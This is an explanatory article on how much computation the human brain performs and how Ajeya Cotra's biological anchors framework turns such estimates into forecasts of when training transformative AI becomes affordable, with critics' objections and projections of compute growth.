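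Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which help the inputs to a neuron's branches, or dendrites, interact. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Dendrites receive most of a neuron's inputs, and neuroscientists disagree about how much processing they do before a signal reaches the cell body.

Earlier work had suggested that a small network could capture a neuron's behavior. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of the subject, describes a 2003 result by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who used a network with two layers of simple units to predict a model neuron's average firing rates. Their network explained 94 percent of the variance, about the same share as the deep network does for voltage. But average firing rates are easier to predict than the individual spikes and the voltage between them,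 which Beniaguev and his colleagues tried to match. The computation needed to model a neuron therefore depends partly on whether the brain uses the exact timing of spikes. Carlsmith guesses that in many contexts, though not all, rates are enough.

He also passes on an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, about how much a neuron's branching can add to the estimate. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply a nonlinear operation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to only 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, they cannot outnumber the inputs, and even one branch per input would raise the total by a factor of no more than about 11.

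This comparison assumes that the simpler neuron also processes all its inputs at every time step. If the baseline counts only arriving spikes, as Carlsmith's synapse budget does, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could require 100 or 1,000 times as many operations. The tree argument makes a figure like 10²¹ less likely, but it does not show that the low end of the range is correct.

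The deep network's size is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the network had 9.2 million adjustable parameters, and its performance was close to its best with four layers. A four-layer version trained for the same paper had 31 million parameters, mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds. Changing the time step can thus change the parameter count by millions, though that choice has little to do with the neuron.

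*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a much smaller model than the deep network, with built-in memory units that fade at different speeds. With a few thousand parameters, it accurately matched the spikes of the same type of detailed neuron model to the millisecond. If we suppose 5,000 parameters, each used once a millisecond at 2 FLOP, one neuron would take 10⁷ FLOP/s and the brain 10¹⁸. This rough estimate is three orders of magnitude lower than the one based on the deep network, but still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

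Reproducing every fluctuation in a neuron's voltage, even as efficiently as possible, may take much more computation than doing the neuron's share of a task, which is what a forecaster needs to estimate. Similarly, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed trying to teach a single neuron to do something deep networks can do, such as recognising handwritten digits, which should be possible if the two really are comparable. Success would be strong evidence for a high estimate of the brain's operations per second. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it could be done.

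More recent work gives some reason to think that complexity inside neurons is useful. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks out of the small model neurons just described, fixing the total number of parameters and varying how many neurons shared them. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best on both tasks tested, which were adding pairs of spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters for the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. They found a similar optimum when they fixed FLOP instead of parameters.

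If the same trade-off holds in biology, evolution may have favoured complicated neurons, and forecasters should be slower to dismiss their inner workings as irrelevant to the brain's computation. Spieler and colleagues don't convert this into an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. They caution that a parameter count doesn't measure how much energy a neuron uses, and that their training method limits what can be concluded about biology from their results. They also cite new work on human neurons by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, which attributes added functional complexity to the shape of the dendrites and the behaviour of the synapses. It is less settled than it was in 2020 how much the detail inside a neuron matters, even though the most efficient known imitation of a neuron needs far less computation than it did then.

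### Scaling up from machines that do the same job

Carlsmith's functional method takes a region of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales the machine's FLOP/s up to the whole brain, without addressing what happens inside a neuron. Moravec's calculation is an example, and Carlsmith updates it with deep networks that predict the retina's output signals. He estimates that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is equivalent to 10³ to 10⁶ retinas, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, which gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

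These networks predict the retina's response to natural images better than simpler models do, but they may be doing a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. Carlsmith counts them as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too low. The retina may not be representative of the brain, because it is more specialised than most regions and changes less with experience.

For a second estimate he uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with something like human accuracy and needs 10⁹ FLOP for each one. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the brain's capacity goes into recognising an image and how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person:

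**brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × shortfall factor ÷ share of the brain**

In his middle case, the network needs 100 times more computation and the task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His lowest and highest assumptions give 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement with the synapse count is weaker evidence than it seems, because he calls the two inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and there is no established way to estimate how much of it is used to classify images.

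### The energy limit

A computer that erases information must give off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can pay for at most:

**20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second**

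If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ with 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits in use when Carlsmith wrote.

These figures are upper bounds only for computers that erase bits the way ours do. In principle, a system can perform very long computations while erasing almost nothing, and if the brain did so, a conventional computer might need more FLOP/s than the limit to match it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain does not do this and is nowhere near the limit. Physical measurements partly support them. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the limit by those factors leaves roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits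 per second. Bits are not FLOP, but the calculation shows how much biological inefficiency could lower the limit.

The brain also cannot use all of its 20 watts for computing. Lennie estimated that 28 percent of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, maintains the resting voltage of neurons. Another 13 percent goes to firing spikes, and 13 percent to pumping ions back afterwards. William Levy and Victoria Calvert later concluded that the cortex uses far more energy for communication than for computation. If computation received a tenth of the brain's energy, the Landauer limit would fall tenfold, to 7 × 10²⁰.

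Such an adjustment lowers an upper bound that was already well above most estimates. It does not change the number of FLOP a computer would need for each spike, so it has no direct effect on the 10¹⁵ figure. How the brain's energy divides between the two uses is also debatable. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as the cell body, and the researchers suggested that this activity could dominate the brain's energy use. If they are right, much of the energy goes to processing inside neurons, where the deep-network result also suggests that more computation takes place.

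### Traffic inside the brain

The communication method relies on the engineering rule of thumb that a well-designed system keeps processing speed in proportion to communication speed. Processors sit idle if data reaches them too slowly, and fast connections are wasted on slow processors. An estimate of the traffic between neurons might therefore indicate how much computation the brain performs.

AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, compared the brain with computers using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large random network. Counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one link, the group estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers averaged 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and at that ratio the estimate for the brain converts to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

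The AI Impacts estimate is not an independent check on Carlsmith's synapse count, because both start from the number of spikes arriving at synapses. The only difference is that Carlsmith multiplies this number by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, while AI Impacts multiplies it by about 550, the ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers. Engineers chose that ratio to suit their customers' work, and evolution may have produced a very different one in the brain.

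In a looser comparison, Christiano judged the brain's capacity for moving information to be comparable or inferior to that of a V100, a $10,000 graphics chip. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain, at least a hundred times below the AI Impacts range. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and offered them mainly to encourage further work.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given suitable software. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10 percent. The mechanistic estimates that seem plausible to him range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he attaches no probability to that range. He is estimating what would be enough for a machine, so the range is not a confidence interval for the brain's true speed.

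Carlsmith's two probabilities are consistent with a 40 percent chance that the requirement lies above 10¹⁵, with most of that chance spread across the next six orders of magnitude. He finds the reasons for going below his mechanistic range more convincing than the reasons for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modeling every one of them may be unnecessary. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary.

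Many of the much higher estimates in the literature are for simulating a brain. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take between 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on the subject leaned towards a level of detail that would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Copying a particular brain may require that much, but a forecast of when a machine could do a person's work doesn't need to assume that the machine simulates molecules.

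Some support for 10¹⁵ comes from outside Carlsmith's work. In 2019, Eric Drexler argued that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. He compared the computing needs of systems for vision, speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. His argument has the usual weakness of the functional method, because he had to decide how much of the brain each system replaces.

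Later forecasts add little independent support for Carlsmith's estimate because they build on it. Cotra drew on his analysis for her own brain figure, and *GATE* still used his 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2025. If his guess about the computation needed per spike is wrong by a factor of 100, the error carries over into all of them.

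## From running a brain to training a model

Hardware that could run a human-level system still needs software, which nobody knows how to write by hand. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into that software, so a forecast that includes the resources needed for training also accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software.

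Cotra estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods available in 2020. She accounts for later improvements in those methods when she works out the date. Anson Ho explains in a 2022 summary for Epoch AI that a transformative model is a single trained system that, if many copies of it were run, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

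### FLOP per subjective second

Cotra starts with run-time compute, measured per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. She needs this unit because developers can run the same model at different speeds. People read three or four words a second. If a language model reads a thousand times faster on hardware a thousand times as powerful as the brain, it does the same amount of computation per word as a person, so its FLOP per subjective second equals the brain's FLOP/s. Running a model faster finishes training sooner but doesn't change the total FLOP.

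Cotra allows a factor of ten for software less efficient than the brain's, which centres her estimate for a transformative model on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She cites a brief comparison by Christiano, who found that human technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run than their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Cotra considers a brain's FLOP/s somewhat like the energy an organ uses, so her factor of ten is at the low end of what his comparison would suggest.

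There is also some evidence that machines are more efficient than brains. Karnofsky describes a comparison between AI systems and honeybees by Guille Costa, then an intern at Open Philanthropy. Costa concluded that AI could do the most impressive things he found bees doing, apparently with about a thousandth of the computation. Karnofsky points out that a bee arguably does a wider range of things than any of the systems Costa compared. With evidence on both sides, a factor of ten is a reasonable guess, and Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction.

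### The six anchors

To estimate training compute from run-time compute, a forecaster also has to decide how much experience the model needs. The brain's "training" could mean one childhood or the whole of animal evolution, so Cotra considers six biological anchors and weights each by her probability that it comes closest to the true requirement. Four of them use a horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it receives one useful unit of feedback.

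| Anchor | What Cotra calculates | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s × seconds from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
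| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for short, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | FLOP/s of all animals × seconds since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% is her probability that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumes that nobody will build transformative AI this century.

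The table above follows Cotra's text, but later summaries give different numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander, counts five anchors and puts evolution at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights, and puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP.

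These differences matter less than they might appear to, because the forecast depends mostly on the middle of the distribution. When the weights are added in order, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, the total passes 50% at the medium horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same dates.

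### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It rests on the idea that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child does. Cotra assumes that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity:

**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP**

The median of 10²⁴ is only ten times the computation that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra thinks this is far too low and raises the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. She calls the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary, but has several reasons for making one.

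Existing systems need much more experience than people do. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly a hundred of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. AlphaStar needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with a rough idea of what faces look like or how objects move, and developers would have to build this into a model or use extra computation for the model to learn it. Cotra also compares a lifetime's computation to what it takes to manufacture an organ rather than run one, and Christiano's comparison suggests a penalty of three to five orders of magnitude for manufacturing.

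Even after this adjustment, Cotra's distribution was so wide that much of it lay within companies' existing budgets. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train. Cotra reasons that if a slightly larger run could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already. She rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduces the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with the largest reductions at the bottom. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raises its median to 10²⁸. The short-horizon distribution loses about 10%, and the others lose less than 5%. The argument works only if companies would have recognised the opportunity and known how to set up the training.

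Cotra sees two ways for the lifetime anchor to be right, and thinks both unlikely. A network with a thousandth or less of the brain's computation might be enough, if it could learn from feedback every few seconds. Or researchers might quickly find a way to train a brain-sized network on far less data than existing trends suggest. She also doubts that the economy would jump straight from 3% annual growth to 30%, as it might if transformative AI were this cheap to train.

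### Training a network the size of a brain

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, although they don't correspond to any biological process. Cotra takes the size of the network from the brain and estimates what it would cost to train with existing methods:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the settings that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to set them. Cotra estimates the constants K and α from theory and from the training of existing networks.

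Cotra works out the number of parameters, P, from F. A typical network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input it processes. She expects a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per subjective second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second, and dividing an F of 10¹⁶ by these figures gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Models with fewer parameters need less data, so she expects developers to keep the number down and picks 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the middle of the range. This is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

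For the amount of data, she uses an exponent α of about 0.8. A network with ten times as many parameters then needs 10^0.8, or 6.3 times, as much data. With the value of 1,700 that she uses for K in an example, the network needs:

**1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points**

This is about two data points per parameter. The medium-horizon anchor has a median horizon of nearly nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so the total is:

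**10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP**

Training would give the model about 650 billion subjective years of experience. Cotra assumes a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, which she considers optimistic. At that price, training would cost two million trillion dollars, the same order of magnitude as Karnofsky's figure for the more demanding cases.

If only the horizon changes, the same calculation gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for the short horizon's median of 32 seconds and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP for the long horizon's median of one year. The calculation's totals exceed Cotra's reported medians by factors of 2 for the long horizon, 7 for the medium and 20 for the short. She combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values, which can give a different result.

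The brain figure enters this formula twice. A tenfold rise in F also means ten times as many parameters, which need 6.3 times as much data. Training compute therefore rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. With a fixed length of training, it would rise only tenfold.

The exponent may be too low. In 2022 DeepMind published new results on how to divide compute between a larger language model and more data. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that data now appeared to grow in direct proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. He calculated that this would multiply the training requirement by ten for a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, since (10⁵)^0.2 = 10. Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters are about 1,700 times GPT-3's 175 billion, so the same correction starting from GPT-3 would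 be a factor of about four. The correction is small next to the gaps between her anchors, but it would make the forecast more sensitive to the brain figure, because raising that figure tenfold would raise training compute a hundredfold.

### How long a model must act before it gets feedback

Developers train a network by making small changes and keeping those that improve its performance. The horizon length is roughly how much the network has to do before they can tell whether a change helped. When a language model predicts the next word, they can tell almost at once. When the task is to prove a difficult theorem or write a novel, the network might need years of subjective time. Because the network has to run throughout, a horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much computation. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky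 reports that the technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of her analysis.

The main argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Standard training is far less efficient, and AlphaStar's took 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra doubts that researchers could design a much more efficient learning method by hand. She thinks they would have to train a model to learn well, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals, whose generations lasted months or years, and it might take about that long to tell which of two models learns better.

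By 2020 meta-learning had produced only limited results. To offer a possible explanation, Cotra estimates the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Few companies would pay that for a model that learns games, so the absence of such a model was weak evidence that meta-learning couldn't work.

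Developers may also find ways to shorten the horizon. They can reward a model for actions that usually bring benefits later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then learn to produce the decision directly. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in essentially this way. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that practises writing the next sentence of an unfinished essay. If it becomes good enough at this, it can write a whole essay without having trained on one.

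A model can also sometimes do well without mastering the long-term part of a task. OpenAI trained a program to play Dota, a team battle game, with a horizon of only about two minutes, even though a game lasts about 20 minutes. The program's skill in combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

In practice, training would probably combine short and long horizons, and a small amount of long-horizon data can account for most of the compute. If 1% of the data points take a year each and the rest take a second, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra also tries a model in which developers devote a fraction q of the data to one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knows what q would be for a transformative model. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training takes about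 150,000 times as much compute.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use horizon length in practice to estimate the cost of training transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and the formula doesn't account for compute-saving techniques such as curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easier tasks. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, as the paper acknowledges, but the problem affects most of Cotra's forecast, because the neural-network and genome anchors, which all use this formula, together have 75% of the weight.

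### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Evolution selected among compact genomes that each grow into a large brain, so it did not have to search through every possible arrangement of synapses. For the genome anchor, Cotra supposes that researchers could do the same. She keeps F at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but sets P to 7.5 × 10⁸, with a horizon of one to 32 years. The model needs so much less data that its median training estimate, 3 × 10³³ FLOP, is below the medium-horizon network's, even though each data point takes years.

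She doubts that anyone could design such a network soon. Each parameter would have to account for about 13 million FLOP per subjective second, compared with at most 1,000 in her brain-sized network. If good results were easy to get with so few parameters, researchers would already be doing it to save money. Existing training methods might also fail to find a good solution among such unusual networks.

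Cotra then tests the idea on the video-game example. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so the anchor implies that a mouse-sized learner would also need only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. With one hour-long data point per parameter, training would have cost between $2 million and $3 million in 2020 instead of $200 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way, which she counts as substantial evidence against the anchor. She still gives it 10%, mainly because genome size might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

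### The evolution anchor and its critics

For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years ago. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm with several thousand synapses:

**10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

The estimate is based on worms because there are so many of them that together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than seven billion people would at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

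Cotra thinks researchers could very likely manage with less computation than this. AlphaStar's training took less computation than all the animals alive in evolutionary times performed in one second, and the result was much more capable than the first animals with neurons, which resembled jellyfish. Natural selection was also inefficient, because populations were larger than the search for intelligence required and an animal's survival often depended on luck. Karnofsky considers the anchor very conservative, because a complete rerun of natural selection ought to rediscover whatever is special about human brains.

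Nuño Sempere and Jennifer Lin object that Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collect this and other criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They report that Sempere estimates that simulating the environment would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Adding even the larger number to 10⁴¹ barely changes the total. Cotra also expects a simulated environment to need much less computation than the model acting in it.

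The arithmetic is a weaker reply than it looks, because 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP is only a lower bound. Spread over 10¹⁶ seconds, it comes to 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole planet, a small fraction of what one H100 chip can do. Simulating the environment would double Cotra's estimate if it took 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm, as much as the worm's nervous system, and simulating the worm's body and the soil around it could easily take more. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's numbers and gave up. They could not work out how crude a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence. They also came to doubt the exercise was worthwhile, since it would replace an estimate of what evolution did with speculation about what might have been enough.

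Other critics would replace or adjust Cotra's estimate:

- A blogger called meanderingmoose puts the cost of simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule at 10⁶⁰ FLOP.
- Ege Erdil converts the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the lowest energy cost that physics allows, and gets 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat his calculation with the efficiency of the human brain and body, and get 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰.
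- Erdil also argues that the true cost could be up to a million times higher than Cotra's figure because of a selection effect. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere.
- Marius Hobbhahn thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that the anchor should have a weight of only 3%.

The choice among these figures has little effect on the forecast. According to Karnofsky, the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. It has a weight of 10%, so it contributes about five percentage points to the overall probability of roughly 80%. If the critics are right that rerunning evolution is infeasible this century, the total falls to about 75% and the median date barely changes.

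### Can the anchors tell us anything about dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejects the whole approach. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can't predict when AI will succeed from how much computation a brain needs. Astral Codex Ten illustrates part of his reasoning with aircraft. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and a forecast based on a steady trend in efficiency would have missed the change. Yudkowsky expected a similar change of method in AI to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant.

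His objection applies most directly to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which equate a biological total with a training requirement and have a combined weight of only 15%. For the neural-network anchors, Cotra uses biology to set the size of the model and to help justify long horizons, but bases the data requirement on experience with real networks. She still has to assume that what held for the networks of 2020 will hold for a network more than a thousand times larger, and that nobody will find a fundamentally different method first.

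Karnofsky responds to sceptics in general and doesn't mention Yudkowsky. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't create transformative AI in one enormous run of trial and error. He also accepts that the anchors can't pinpoint a date in the way that a climate model predicts a temperature, because they leave out factors that are almost certain to matter. But he thinks they can still show which dates would be surprising. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers will be able to afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He gives his own probabilities for transformative AI, along with the range he would find reasonable in someone else:

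| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| By 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| By 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

This is a good reply to the claim that the anchors provide no information, because it does not require machines to use computation as brains do. If brute-force training would eventually work, developers will probably succeed by the time they can afford it, and a better method would only let them succeed sooner.

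The reply does much less to limit how soon transformative AI could arrive. Karnofsky thinks the probability of its arriving by 2036 is no more than 50%, partly because developers may not be able to afford long-horizon training by then and may still lack suitable data. Neither obstacle would matter much if someone found a method that needed far less training. He accepts that this could happen, perhaps with help from neuroscience, but sees no particular reason to expect it within 15 years.

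Yudkowsky thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. He therefore expected an earlier date whether or not deep learning succeeded. Astral Codex Ten concludes that researchers had not switched to a new method by 2026, but that he was basically right to expect AI before 2050.

Epoch AI criticises the model because its many free variables produce a very broad range of training requirements. The medians alone run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, it would take 26 years to get from the lowest median to the highest.

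## From a compute requirement to a date

The date that a training requirement implies depends on how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. The last calculation used half an order of magnitude a year only as an illustration. Cotra expected slower growth than that after 2025. Measurements since 2020 suggest that the rate has been about one order of magnitude a year.

The requirement and the projection must use the same base year. Cotra states her requirements for 2020 algorithms, so a later run has to be converted into the compute that 2020 algorithms would have needed for the same result. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP for a run in 2025, and algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020. Matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute, so it counts as about 2.4 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. Its gap to a requirement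 of 10³¹ FLOP is 1.6 OOMs, while the raw 10²⁷ would give a gap of four.

### Four sources of growth

Growth in effective compute is a product of four yearly multiples:

**growth = spending × FLOP per dollar × length of training run × algorithmic progress**

The first three together give the growth of physical compute. FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve and become cheaper to make. The length of a training run matters because a developer that owns its chips can get twice as many FLOP from them by training one model for six months instead of three. But Cotra defines spending as the cost of the compute in a single run, so a run twice as long already costs twice as much, and multiplying separately by length would count the extra time twice.

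Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* depicts the fourth multiple as a leftward shift of the line that relates capabilities to training compute. A single number describes this shift well if an innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, but not if it saves a larger fraction in large runs than in small ones.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives examples of technical innovations from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including improvements to "mixture-of-experts" networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch sees them as part of a pattern in which new techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year.

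### Cotra's inputs and result

Cotra started from a price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and projected three of the four multiples:

| Factor | Projection | Yearly multiple | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | 1.41 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 10²⁴ |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.26–1.41 | 1 to 5 OOMs in total |

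She thought the most expensive runs of 2020 had cost a few million dollars, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant spending would almost triple every year. With algorithmic progress of 30% a year, her inputs imply that effective compute grows about fivefold a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold a year after that.

To set a ceiling on spending, Cotra looked at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government could spend 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would probably be worth more. The whole project would then cost 5% of one year's GDP. If that is five times the cost of the final training run, the run would cost 1% of GDP.

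Cotra's median for the year in which somebody could afford the training run was 2052. She rounded this to 2050 for transformative AI itself because she guessed that the reasons to expect a delay, such as a lack of suitable data, roughly cancelled out the chance of a cheaper route. This is why *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050, while *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of her report, gives 2052 and a 10% chance by 2031. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the median at 2053. Cotra thought any median from 2040 to 2080 was plausible.

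Other forecasters expected much slower growth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's projections with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, who took part in a tournament on existential risk. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of the mid-2020s was $35 million, while Cotra's was $1 billion. They also expected the price of compute to take 4.1 years to halve, compared with Cotra's 2.5.

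### When growth reaches a ceiling

At Cotra's rates, spending on one run reaches 1% of American GDP, roughly $400 billion, in the early 2040s. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which she puts at 3% a year. The yearly multiple for effective compute falls from 2.4 to 1.03 × 1.32 × 1.3, or about 1.8. A tenfold increase then takes four years instead of a little over two and a half.

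These rates give a rough check on Cotra's median date. A $1 billion run in 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 2020 terms. If this grows by 0.385 OOMs a year for seventeen years and by 0.25 a year after that, it reaches 3 × 10³⁴, the median for the medium-horizon network, in about 2045. Cotra's date is later partly because her curves flatten gradually as they approach their ceilings, while this calculation assumes the full growth rate until spending reaches its limit.

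According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, the other two factors in Cotra's model also end, algorithmic gains after about 45 years and price gains after about 50. From about 2070, only economic growth adds compute, and at 3% a year it takes 78 years to multiply compute by another factor of ten. The probability under the evolution anchor therefore reaches 50% by about 2090 and barely rises afterwards.

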